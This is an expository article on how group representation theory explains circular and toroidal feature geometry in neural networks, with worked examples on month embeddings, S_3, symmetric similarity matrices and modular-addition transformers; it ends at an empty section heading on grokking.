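# Group representation theory as an explanation of feature geometry in neural networks

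## Groups, representations and what the explanation claims

Group representation theory is the branch of algebra that describes symmetries with matrices. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use it to explain a recurring pattern in activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes from each input. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and when the inputs are related in a regular way, the points often form a regular figure such as a circle, a torus or a sphere. The proposed explanation is that a symmetry group moves the inputs among themselves, and that the figure is the set of points reached by applying the simplest matrix versions of that group to a single point.

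The months of the year are a well-known case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped directions that point in similar ways. One group in each model held the months, arranged in calendar order around a circle. Llama 3 8B shows a similar circle for questions such as "Four months from January is". In GPT-2, a further direction, a kind of overall intensity, sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

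A circular arrangement of the twelve months differs from other arrangements because a shift of one month becomes a rotation by 30 degrees. A language model's architecture does not require the circle, since twelve perpendicular or random directions would keep the months apart just as well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a pattern in text, where the frequency with which two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them.

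### Groups, actions and orbits

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. Formally, it is a set G with an associative rule for combining any two elements g and h into an element gh of G, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. For example, the calendar shifts "move on by m months", for m from 0 to 11, form the cyclic group Z_12, in which composition is addition modulo 12. Z_12 is Abelian, which means that the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference. The six permutations of three objects form the group S_3, which is not Abelian, because swapping the first two objects and then cycling all three gives a different result from cycling first and then swapping.

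A group action is a rule by which each element of a group moves the points of some set, such that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying gh. For example, Z_12 acts on the months, and the element 4 moves January to May. The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can move it to. January's orbit under Z_12 is all twelve months, but under the smaller group {0, 3, 6, 9} it is January, April, July and October, and the months split into three separate orbits.

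The transformations that leave a point in place form a subgroup, called the stabilizer of the point. For the months the stabilizer is trivial, because only the shift by zero leaves January in place. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) uses the mathematical term torsor for a set of this kind, where exactly one group element takes any given point to any other. Months can then be identified with group elements by choosing one month as zero, and the choice does not affect the geometry. The sphere is a homogeneous space under rotations, meaning that some rotation takes any given point to any other, but it is not a torsor, because every rotation about the axis through a point leaves that point in place.

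A coset of a subgroup H is a shifted copy gH, the set of all products gh with h in H. The subgroup {0, 6} of Z_12 has six cosets: {0, 6}, {1, 7}, {2, 8} and so on up to {5, 11}. The points in the orbit of a point x correspond one to one to the cosets of its stabilizer, because two group elements g and g' send x to the same place exactly when g' = gh for some h that leaves x fixed. *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) states more generally that any action with a single orbit is a copy of the group's action on some set of cosets. *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (2023) uses this result to design a network that encodes each data point as a subset of the group, so it can handle points that some transformations leave unchanged.

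A small but testable consequence is that an orbit of Z_12 can have only 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 points, because the number of points in an orbit is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabilizer.

### Representations and their irreducible parts

Networks store vectors, so the theory needs groups that act on vectors. A representation assigns to each group element g an invertible matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). For example, Z_12 has a representation that maps a shift of m months to a rotation of the plane by 30m degrees. Rotating by 60 degrees and then by 120 gives a rotation of 180 degrees, just as shifting by two months and then by four gives a shift of six.

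Every finite group also has a regular representation, in which the group permutes its own elements. Each element h gets its own coordinate, and g moves the entry at h's coordinate to that of gh. For Z_12, the matrices are 12 by 12 and cyclically shift a list of twelve numbers. This is the natural starting point for a network whose inputs are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the one-hot input by choosing any fixed vector x and representing each group element g by the vector that g's matrix sends x to.

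A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if no subspace other than zero and the whole space is preserved by all its matrices. The regular representation of Z_12 is not irreducible. Shifting a list with the same number in all twelve places leaves it unchanged, so the line of constant lists is a smaller preserved subspace. The textbook *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) begins its treatment of finite groups by proving Maschke's theorem, which guarantees that any representation of a finite group over the real or complex numbers can be split repeatedly until only irreps remain. The proof takes any projection onto a preserved subspace and averages it over the group. The result is still a projection onto that subspace, and the vectors it sends to zero form a complementary preserved subspace.

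The regular representation splits into all the irreps of the group, and each irrep appears as many times as it has complex dimensions. The squares of the dimensions therefore add up to the size of the group. For Z_12 the sum is twelve ones. S_3 has two one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep, which appears twice, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. All copies of one irrep together make up its isotypic subspace, so the two copies of the two-dimensional irrep of S_3 form a four-dimensional isotypic subspace. The group determines this subspace but not how to split it into two copies, since many splits are equally good. A theory based on symmetry alone can therefore predict the subspace that a network uses but not the axes inside it.

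Two tools make irreps easy to detect. The character of a representation ρ maps each group element g to the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace stays the same under a change of coordinates, which is useful for networks because their coordinates are arbitrary. The group Fourier transform takes a function f on the group and computes, for each irrep ρ, the sum over all g of f(g) times the conjugate transpose of ρ(g). For a cyclic group, this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which splits a periodic signal into waves. For non-abelian groups, some of the coefficients are matrices instead of single numbers.

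### The twelve months in numbers

Z_12 has twelve complex irreps, all one-dimensional, one for each frequency k from 0 to 11. The irrep with frequency k represents a shift of m months as multiplication by e^(2πikm/12), which rotates the complex plane by 30k degrees per month. The number of distinct points this produces depends on k.

| Frequency k | Turn per month | Distinct points | Months that share January's point |
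|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 12 | none |
| 2 | 60° | 6 | July |
| 3 | 90° | 4 | May, September |
| 4 | 120° | 3 | April, July, October |
| 5 | 150° | 12 | none |
| 6 | 180° | 2 | March, May, July, September, November |

At k = 1 the months lie in order around a circle, like the hours on a clock. At k = 2 they go round the circle twice and share six points, so January coincides with July and February with August. Each such pair is a coset of {0, 6}, the subgroup that acts trivially at this frequency. At k = 5 the months again occupy twelve evenly spaced points, but in a different order, with January between June and August. Identifying the frequency from a plot of twelve evenly spaced points therefore requires checking the labels.

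A network can use several frequencies at once. With two, each month has a position on each of two circles, and this pair of positions is a point on a torus, the surface whose points are given by two angles. At k = 1 and k = 2, the twelve months lie along a closed curve that winds once around the torus in one direction and twice in the other. At k = 3 and k = 4, neither frequency alone separates all the months, because k = 3 gives only four points and k = 4 only three. Together, they give each month its own position on a 4 by 3 grid on the torus.

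The group does not determine which frequencies appear or how large each circle is. In the word-embedding model that Storan and colleagues study, the text determines both, because the radius of each circle is the square root of a Fourier coefficient of the co-occurrence statistics. For pure arithmetic modulo 12, k = 5 works as well as k = 1, since both place the twelve residues at distinct points and turn addition into rotation.

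The complex irreps of Z_12 are one-dimensional, but the circles in actual networks occupy planes because activations are real numbers. Frequencies k and 12 − k turn by the same angle in opposite directions, so their complex values are conjugates, and a real-valued signal that contains one must contain the other to an equal degree. Together they form a real plane with a cosine and a sine as its axes, on which a shift by one month acts as a rotation by 30k degrees. This plane is irreducible over the real numbers, because a rotation by anything other than 0 or 180 degrees preserves no line. Ten of the twelve complex frequencies form five such planes, for k from 1 to 5. The other two, k = 0 and k = 6, have no separate partner, so each stays a line. The k = 0 frequency is constant, and k = 6 alternates between +1 and −1 from month to month.

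### Three objects in a plane

S_3 is an example of a group in which the order of operations matters. The textbook realizes the two-dimensional irrep of S_3 as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, with corner 3 at the point (1, 0) and corners 1 and 2 at 120 and 240 degrees. The cycle (123), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, becomes a rotation by 120 degrees. The swap (12) becomes a reflection across the horizontal axis, which exchanges corners 1 and 2 and leaves corner 3 in place.

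The reflection sends a unit vector at 10 degrees to −10 degrees, and the two rotations send this pair to 110 and 130 degrees and to 230 and 250 degrees. The orbit has six points, one for each permutation, which form a hexagon whose gaps alternate between 20 and 100 degrees. Starting at 30 degrees would make the hexagon regular.

As the starting angle shrinks to zero, the points merge in pairs, and at (1, 0) the orbit is a triangle. The starting vector now has a stabilizer consisting of the identity and the swap (12), and the three corners correspond to its cosets. Corner 3 corresponds to the identity and (12), corner 1 to (123) and (13), which both carry object 3 to place 1, and corner 2 to (132) and (23). The hexagon and the triangle come from the same irrep and differ only in the starting vector. The points a network learns can therefore look like a table of cosets and like an irrep at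 the same time.

The characters of S_3 fit in a small table.

| Irrep of S_3 | Identity | Each of 3 swaps | Each of 2 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The character table can be used to decompose a representation that is common in machine learning, three one-hot vectors that the group permutes. The trace of a permutation matrix counts the objects that stay in place, which gives 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a 3-cycle. This is the sum of the trivial row and the triangle row. Subtracting the average of the three vectors removes the trivial part and leaves an equilateral triangle in a plane. The Fourier transform on S_3 uses the same three irreps to turn six numbers, one per permutation, into two single numbers and one 2 by 2 matrix. If the function equals 1 on the coset containing the identity and (12), and 0 elsewhere,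 the three coefficients are 2, 0 and the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0, which has rank one.

The triangle's plane has a different origin from the plane of the months. Its irrep is already two-dimensional over the complex numbers and can be written with real matrices, so it doesn't need to be combined with its conjugate. Since both groups produce planes, finding a plane in a network's activations is not enough to identify the group that produced it. Storan and colleagues sort the cases with the Frobenius–Schur indicator, the average of the character at g² over the group. It equals 1 for irreps that can be written with real matrices, such as the triangle's, and 0 for those that need a distinct conjugate partner, such as k = 1. It equals −1 for a third, rarer type, which has a real-valued character but can't be written with real matrices. An example is the two-dimensional irrep of the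 eight-element quaternion group, whose real version needs four dimensions.

### Where the symmetry comes from

An explanation by symmetry must identify the symmetry, and researchers have looked for it in three places.

The group may be part of the task. Marchetti and colleagues train networks to read a sequence of group elements and output their product, as one would to keep track of a Rubik's Cube through a series of moves. Modular addition, the most studied task of this kind, is the case of two elements from a cyclic group. In these tasks the group is exact, and the experimenter knows it in advance, having built the task from it.

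The symmetry may instead lie in the statistics of the data. Storan and colleagues note that the networks in earlier work learned a group operation, whereas a word-embedding model learns from ordinary text in which certain statistics barely change when the group shifts the words. For months, this requires that shifting two words by the same amount leave their normalized co-occurrence unchanged, so that April and June have about the same value as October and December. This symmetry is approximate, and researchers have to measure it before using it as an explanation.

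Some transformations of the inputs may also preserve their meaning. Shifting or reflecting a photograph preserves the scene, and renumbering the atoms of a molecule does not change its physical properties. An output is invariant if it stays the same under such a transformation, like the name of the animal in the photograph, and equivariant if it changes in a matching way, like the animal's position. The symmetry is exact for the atoms but only approximate for photographs, because part of a shifted scene moves out of the frame.

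The three sources can coincide, which makes the months a harder case than they appear. Z_12 is present both in the statistics of a language model's training text and in the task of counting forward on the calendar, and the circle looks the same in either case.

### What "the network learned the irreps" can mean

Papers in this field often report that a network has learned the irreducible representations of a group. This phrase can refer to any of three claims, which differ in strength and require different evidence.

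The weakest claim is that the main directions of the space the activations span lie in the isotypic subspaces of a few irreps. Storan and colleagues measure this with a score they call isotypic energy, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how far a given subspace belongs to one irrep. The score must be compared with chance, because any twelve points, even random ones, have a Fourier transform over Z_12, and some of their variance will be at k = 1. For a two-dimensional irrep of a group with 24 elements, chance gives a score of about 0.17. The claim is informative only when the activations concentrate on few irreps, or keep different irreps in separate directions, far more than random points would.

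A stronger claim is that individual neurons specialize. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for a two-layer network that learns a group's multiplication table. In an idealized version of its training, each neuron's weights converge to one irrep and its conjugate, and the Fourier coefficients at all other irreps go to zero. Activations can span the right subspace without this specialization. For example, two neurons whose responses are the sum and the difference of a k = 1 wave and a k = 2 wave span the same space as two neurons that carry one wave each.

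The strongest claim is that the network computes the answer by multiplying representations, using the identity ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For example, if the months are on a circle with January at 0 degrees, four months after March is 60 + 120 = 180 degrees, which is July. Computing this from coordinates requires multiplying activations, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For S_3, the network must multiply two 2 by 2 matrices in the right order. A clean circle or a set of specialized neurons isn't enough to show that the network does this, since a later layer could read positions off the circle and look up a memorized answer. Showing it requires tracing the calculation through the weights, or altering the activations and checking that the output changes as the multiplication rule predicts.

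A model can represent the months on a circle without having a working method for adding them. Engels and colleagues found such a circle in GPT-2, but the model answered only 10 of their 144 calendar arithmetic questions correctly, so something else must have produced the circle.

### Irreducible representations and irreducible features

Engels and colleagues use "irreducible" in a second, unrelated sense, which depends on a feature's probability distribution and involves no group. They define a feature as a function from inputs to vectors. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or form a mixture, in which one part is zero on some of the inputs and the rest of the distribution lies elsewhere. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and a one-hot code for a dog's breed is a mixture. Since real activations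 rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations, and the other measures how often some projection of the feature is close to zero.

A group can act irreducibly on a reducible feature, and an irreducible feature can carry a reducible action. Three one-hot vectors, once centred, form a triangle on which S_3 acts irreducibly, but as a feature the triangle is a mixture and therefore reducible. Conversely, a continuous feature for the time of year might trace one circle once and another circle twice each year. The action on these four dimensions is reducible because it preserves each circle's plane. The feature is still irreducible, because the date fixes both positions together and no choice of axes makes them independent or switches one of them off. Engels and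 colleagues describe their definition as "purely statistical and not intervention based", so a high score on it is not evidence for a group action or for a calculation that uses one.

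## Why an exact symmetry produces irreducible representations

A similarity matrix M records how alike each pair of items is. Its entries might be inner products between a network's embeddings, or a measure of how often two words occur together. Suppose a group acts on the items, and applying any group element g to both items in a pair leaves their similarity unchanged, so M(gx, gy) = M(x, y). This condition alone implies that irreducible representations appear in the geometry of the items, and the proof uses only basic linear algebra.

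### Matrices that commute with the group

Let P_g be the permutation matrix that moves each item x to gx. *Group Symmetry and Covariance Regularization* (2011) writes the symmetry condition as M = P_g M P_gᵀ, which means that applying the same permutation to the rows and columns of M leaves it unchanged. The transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse, so multiplying both sides on the right by P_g gives M P_g = P_g M, which means that M commutes with the group.

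An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Because M commutes with P_g, we have M(P_g v) = P_g(Mv) = λ(P_g v), so P_g v is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The group therefore keeps each vector within its eigenspace, the space of all vectors that share an eigenvalue, so each eigenspace is a representation of the group.

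Schur's lemma explains why these representations are usually irreducible. As *Deep Ridgelet Transform and Unified Universality Theorem* (2024) states it, a unitary representation is irreducible exactly when the only operators that commute with it are multiples of the identity. We need only the forward direction here. If a matrix T commutes with a complex irrep, it has at least one eigenvalue λ, and the group preserves the eigenspace of λ by the argument above. An irrep has no smaller nonzero preserved subspace, so this eigenspace is the whole space and T = λI. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) also uses a companion result, that a commuting map from one irrep to an inequivalent one must be zero. So M cannot mix different irreps, and it rescales an irrep that occurs only once by a single factor.

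An eigenspace can be larger than one irrep only if two irreps happen to have the same eigenvalue. Almost any small symmetry-preserving change to the similarities would give them different eigenvalues, and in this sense the eigenspaces are generically irreducible. Because M is real, a wave and its complex conjugate always share an eigenvalue, so "irreducible" here means irreducible over the real numbers.

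If M holds the inner products of a set of embeddings, its eigenvectors supply coordinates for them. Giving item x the coordinate √λ · v(x) for each unit eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ reproduces the embeddings up to a rotation or reflection. Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average embedding. When the items correspond one to one to group elements, Storan and colleagues show that this subtraction removes the trivial irrep and changes nothing else.

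### Four items on a square

Take four items, numbered 0 to 3, on which the cyclic group Z_4 acts by shifting the numbers. Each item has similarity 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the item opposite. The first row of the similarity matrix M is (2, 1, 0, 1), and each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The wave with frequency k has eigenvalue 2 + 2cos(90°·k).

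| Frequency | Real eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2, twice |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The two eigenvectors in the middle row have length √2. Scaling them to length 1 and then multiplying by √λ = √2 leaves them unchanged, so the items get the coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These are the corners of a square, and shifting the items by one place turns the square by 90 degrees. The eigenvalue 4 gives every item a third coordinate equal to 1, which moves the square without changing its shape. With all three coordinates, neighbours have inner product 0 + 1 = 1 and opposite items have inner product −1 + 1 = 0, matching the entries of the matrix.

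Changing the similarities to (2, 1, 1, 1) makes the eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and 1. The square's plane and the alternating wave merge into one three-dimensional eigenspace, where the items form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The last three eigenvalues are equal because every permutation of the four items now preserves the similarities, and the three-dimensional eigenspace is irreducible under this larger group, S_4.

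### Groups in which order matters

For a non-commutative group, a single irrep can account for a repeated eigenvalue without being paired with its conjugate. If the items again correspond one to one to the group elements, the symmetry condition reduces M to a function C on the group, with M(g, h) = C(g⁻¹h). Storan and colleagues prove that an irrep ρ of dimension d contributes d eigenvalues, each repeated at least d times.

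The proof uses the d by d matrix Ĉ(ρ), the sum over all k in the group of C(k)ρ(k). Let u be an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, and give each item g the d coordinates ρ(g)u. Applying M replaces the coordinates of g by the sum over h of C(g⁻¹h)ρ(h)u. Substituting h = gk turns this sum into ρ(g)Ĉ(ρ)u, which equals λρ(g)u. Each of the d coordinates, taken across all items, is therefore an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, and the items lie on the orbit of u. The similarities determine the starting vector u and the size of the figure, and the irrep determines everything else about it.

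In S_3, a single similarity matrix can produce both the triangle of cosets and the hexagon. Let C be 4 at the identity, 2 at the swap (12), 1 at both 3-cycles and 0 at the other two swaps. The trivial irrep has eigenvalue 8 and the sign irrep has eigenvalue 4. For the triangle irrep, Ĉ is the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1, so the similarity matrix has eigenvalues 8, 4, 5, 5, 1 and 1.

In the plane with eigenvalue 5, the starting vector is (1, 0), so the permutations form the triangle. Each corner contains two permutations, g and g(12), and C makes these pairs the most similar. In the plane with eigenvalue 1, the starting vector is (0, 1), which gives a regular hexagon.

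If C instead gives all three swaps the value 2, the matrix Ĉ becomes 3 times the identity, and the eigenvalue 3 appears four times. Storan and colleagues show that whenever C is constant on conjugacy classes (sets of elements of the same type, such as all swaps), each irrep has a single eigenvalue, repeated d² times. The similarities then no longer determine a particular starting vector.

### From an invariant network to its weights

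*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) derives irreps from a network's weights instead of from similarities between items. The network's input is a signal on the group, a list with one number x_g for each element g. For a cyclic group, the signal could be the brightness at evenly spaced points on a ring. Each neuron i has a weight W_i(g) for every element and computes the sum of W_i(g)x_g over all g. The weights are complex numbers if the group is commutative and may be square matrices otherwise.

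The theorem applies to networks with a property called unitary symmetries. In such a network, if two settings of the weights compute the same function and each neuron's weights have the same overall size in both, then the settings differ only by a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation, applied to each neuron. For example, a neuron that outputs |Wx|², the squared size of its weighted sum, has this property. If W and W' give the same output for every input, they are zero on the same inputs, so one is a multiple of the other. Since W and W' have the same size, that multiple must be a phase, a complex number of size 1.

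The remaining assumption is that the function is invariant when the group shifts the input. In these networks, shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way. An invariant network therefore computes the same function with shifted weights.

For a single |Wx|² neuron on Z_4, shifting the weights by one place must multiply them all by a fixed phase c. Each weight is then c times the one before it, and four steps lead back to the first weight, so c⁴ = 1 and c is 1, i, −1 or −i. The weights are therefore a constant multiple of (1, c, c², c³), which is one of the four waves of Z_4.

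The general proof assigns each group element g a unitary matrix ρ_i(g) instead of a phase. Shifting by h and then by g is the same as shifting by gh, so ρ_i(gh) = ρ_i(g)ρ_i(h) and the matrices form a representation. This step requires the neuron's weight matrices to span the space of all matrices of their size, and the same condition makes the representation irreducible. If the neuron's weights are single numbers, the condition means only that they are not all zero. The weights are then W_i(g) = W_i' ρ_i(g)†, where † denotes the conjugate transpose and W_i' is a fixed matrix, so each neuron holds one irreducible representation up to a fixed linear map.

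Nothing so far prevents every neuron from learning the same irrep. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues rule this out by adding an orthogonality condition, W†W = |G|·I, where |G| is the number of group elements. Two neurons with the same irrep would violate this condition. Every irrep then appears exactly once, and the weights together form the whole group Fourier transform, up to the fixed matrices W_i'.

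Given the full transform, one can read the group's multiplication table from the weights. One first sets the weights at the identity element to the identity matrix, which removes the freedom in W_i'. To multiply g by h, one multiplies their weights neuron by neuron and finds the element whose weights are closest to the result. In Z_4, the weights for a shift by one are (1, i, −1, −i) and those for a shift by two are (1, −1, 1, −1). Their product is (1, −i, −1, i), the weights for a shift by three.

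Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues tested this procedure on networks with outputs of the |Wx|² type, generalized to matrices. They trained on pairs of random signals, one a shifted copy of the other, with no label for the shift. The loss penalized any difference between the two outputs and any departure from orthogonality. They report correct tables, up to a renaming of the elements, for the cyclic group of order six, for three copies of Z_2 and for S_3.

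These experiments help the network by giving it matrix sizes that match the irreps of the true group. There are only two groups of order six, so the sizes alone distinguish S_3 from the cyclic group. The product of three copies of Z_2 is a harder test, because all commutative groups of order eight have eight one-dimensional irreps and the sizes can't distinguish between them. The network is also trained directly for invariance and orthogonality, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training would produce either one.

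The theorem also covers only part of deep learning. It assumes complex weights, but standard networks have real ones. For deep networks, it describes only the first layer and adds conditions on the later layers. Whether attention fits the framework is an open question. The theory predicts waves that extend over the whole group, whereas the filters in vision networks are often localized.

### What the symmetry leaves open

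As with the months, the symmetry does not determine which irreps have the largest eigenvalues. Four items with similarities (3, 1, 2, 1) have the same Z_4 symmetry as those on the square, but the eigenvalues are 7, 1, 3 and 1. After centring, the strongest direction is now the alternating wave, which puts opposite items at the same point. A one-dimensional embedding would keep this wave and lose the square. In networks trained on group multiplication, the choice of irreps depends on training. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, that researchers still discover this choice "after the fact".

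Symmetry can at least limit how much weight an irrep gets. *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (2024) studies very wide transformer-like networks, for which a kernel, a similarity function on inputs, determines how many examples the network needs to learn a pattern. The kernel's eigenvalues are positive and add up to about 1. The eigenvalue of an irrep of dimension d appears d times, so it can be at most about 1/d. The network therefore needs more examples to learn patterns that belong to large irreps.

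If an irrep occurs m times, the symmetry reduces the problem to an m by m matrix whose eigenvectors depend on the actual similarities, so symmetry alone does not determine a basis.

Individual neurons have a similar freedom. Suppose a network on Z_4 adds the outputs of two |Wx|² neurons with equal coefficients. The total is the same whether each neuron holds one wave, or one neuron holds the sum of the two waves and the other holds their difference, each divided by √2. The theorem for deep networks excludes this case by requiring the later layers to give the neurons different coefficients. Even when the network's output is exactly invariant, specialized neurons therefore require an additional asymmetry in the network.

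### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real data satisfy M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) only roughly. To see how much of the structure survives, we can compare M with its average over the group, M̄, which satisfies the equation exactly. The error is E = M − M̄, and its size, ‖E‖, is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. Each eigenvalue of M is within ‖E‖ of the corresponding eigenvalue of M̄, but the eigenvectors can differ much more.

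Let v be a unit eigenvector of M with eigenvalue μ, and let w be the part of v that lies outside a given eigenspace of M̄. Taking the part of (M̄ + E)v = μv outside that eigenspace gives (μ − M̄)w on one side and the outside part of Ev on the other. If all the other eigenvalues of M̄ are at least δ away from μ, the first has length at least δ|w|, and the second has length at most ‖E‖, so |w| ≤ ‖E‖/δ. This is a simple form of the Davis–Kahan theorem. It means that v lies almost entirely in the eigenspace when the error E is small compared with the gap δ.

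For the square, the plane's eigenvalue is 2 and the other eigenvalues are 4 and 0. An error of size 0.1 moves the eigenvalue 2 by at most 0.1, so δ is at least 1.9 and at most about 5 percent of the length of v can lie outside the plane. With similarities (2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), the plane is less stable because its eigenvalue is 1.6 and the alternating wave's is 1.4. The same error could tilt an eigenvector out of the plane by 22.5 degrees. The three-dimensional space that contains both irreps is still stable, since the only other eigenvalue is 3.4.

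There is no gap within the plane, so even a tiny error determines the axes. If items 0 and 2 become slightly more similar to themselves and items 1 and 3 slightly less, the axes run along the diagonals and the square becomes a rhombus. If the error strengthens the pairs 0–1 and 2–3 and weakens the other two pairs of neighbours, the axes turn by 45 degrees and the square becomes a rectangle. In a plot of real embeddings, the plane can therefore be evidence of a symmetry even when the individual principal components within it reflect only noise.

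Uneven sampling is another source of error. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014) proves that if a dataset contains every transformed copy of a template equally often, coordinates in a basis of irreps are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each irrep. Real datasets rarely meet this condition, and according to the paper, the result should hold only to the degree that the data's density is invariant under the transformations.

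Nearly equal spectra can also be a sign of a hidden symmetry. *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* uses this to test whether correlations between words in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, depend on the words' positions. If every permutation of the positions preserved the correlations, all waves over position except the constant one would belong to a single irrep, so their correlation matrices would be the same. The sampled matrices were very similar, with almost identical eigenvalues, and differed clearly from the matrix of the constant wave. The test covers only correlations between pairs of words, so it does not show that word order is unimportant for meaning.

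A multiplication table is discrete, so a small error can leave it unchanged. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues prove that their procedure still recovers the exact table if the network is close enough to invariant and its weights are close enough to orthogonal. The tolerance shrinks as the group grows. With perfectly orthogonal weights, a neuron's shifted weights must match a unitary copy of the originals to within about 0.20 for a group of six elements and about 0.06 for a group of 100. In their experiments with noisy signals, most of the 20 training runs still gave the correct table with noise of up to about half a standard deviation. Beyond a critical noise level, the success rate fell sharply to zero.

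## Modular addition: circles and tori in small networks

Modular addition, the group operation of the cyclic group Z_p, gives the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. Experimenters usually choose a prime p so that every nonzero frequency puts the numbers 0 to p − 1 at different points on its circle.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The input is a, b and an equals sign. Four attention heads carry information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where a layer of 512 neurons processes it. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. The output weights then turn the result into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer.

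The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. Training included weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Accuracy quickly reached 100 percent on the training pairs, but it stayed low on the test pairs and rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

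### Adding by rotating

The network could give each number any vector in 128 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of these embeddings across the 113 numbers and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial amplitude. The later layers use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each number therefore has a position on five circles.

The embedding supplies cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, and the same for b. The attention heads and neurons multiply these and combine the products using the angle-addition formulas, as in the calendar example, to get cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), the coordinates of the sum. The output weights for each candidate answer c combine these coordinates into cos(w_k(a+b−c)), and the network adds the results for all five frequencies to give the logit for c. Each term is half the trace of the rotation that represents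 a+b−c, so the logit is a weighted sum of characters. It is largest when a+b−c is zero, the identity of the group.

Two of the four attention heads supply some of the products, at frequencies 35 and 52. The share of attention that each of these heads gives to a rather than b is a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies the embeddings by this share. The other two heads mainly make the embeddings larger, so the products for the remaining three frequencies must come mostly from the ReLU neurons.

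### Why one circle is not enough

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores cos(0) = 1. At k = 1, the highest-scoring wrong answers are one too high and one too low. They score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which leaves a gap of only about 0.0015. Any other single frequency leaves the same gap, because it places the 113 answers at the same evenly spaced points on the circle in a different order. At k = 14, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the correct one, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113.

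A network could widen the gap by making the wave larger, but a gap of 10 between logits would require an amplitude of about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Adding a second frequency widens the gap with much smaller weights. At k = 35, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.99, so its total score is now far below that of the correct answer.

If the network's five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.59. Per unit of amplitude, this gap is about 300 times as large as the gap for a single circle.

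### Testing the account by ablation

To test whether the network adds using these waves, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of it and measured the loss on its answers. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only ten directions of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
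| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a fitted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the original loss is already close to zero. The last row is more informative, since removing ten of the 512 directions makes the network do worse than chance. The fitted sum of five cosines also explains 95 percent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

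The second row shows that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's activity. This is good evidence that neurons specialize in single irreps, though about 15 percent of them fall short of that threshold.

Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, but not the same ones. Removing the key frequencies again made each network worse than chance. For a prime modulus, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves addition and permutes the frequencies, so the addition table gives no reason to use one frequency over another. The choice must therefore depend on the random starting weights and the random selection of training pairs.

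*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the same Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, so the algorithm is not specific to transformers. The paper also shows, by altering the weights, that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a solution can exist without training reaching it, so why training finds these features is a separate question.

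### What happens during grokking

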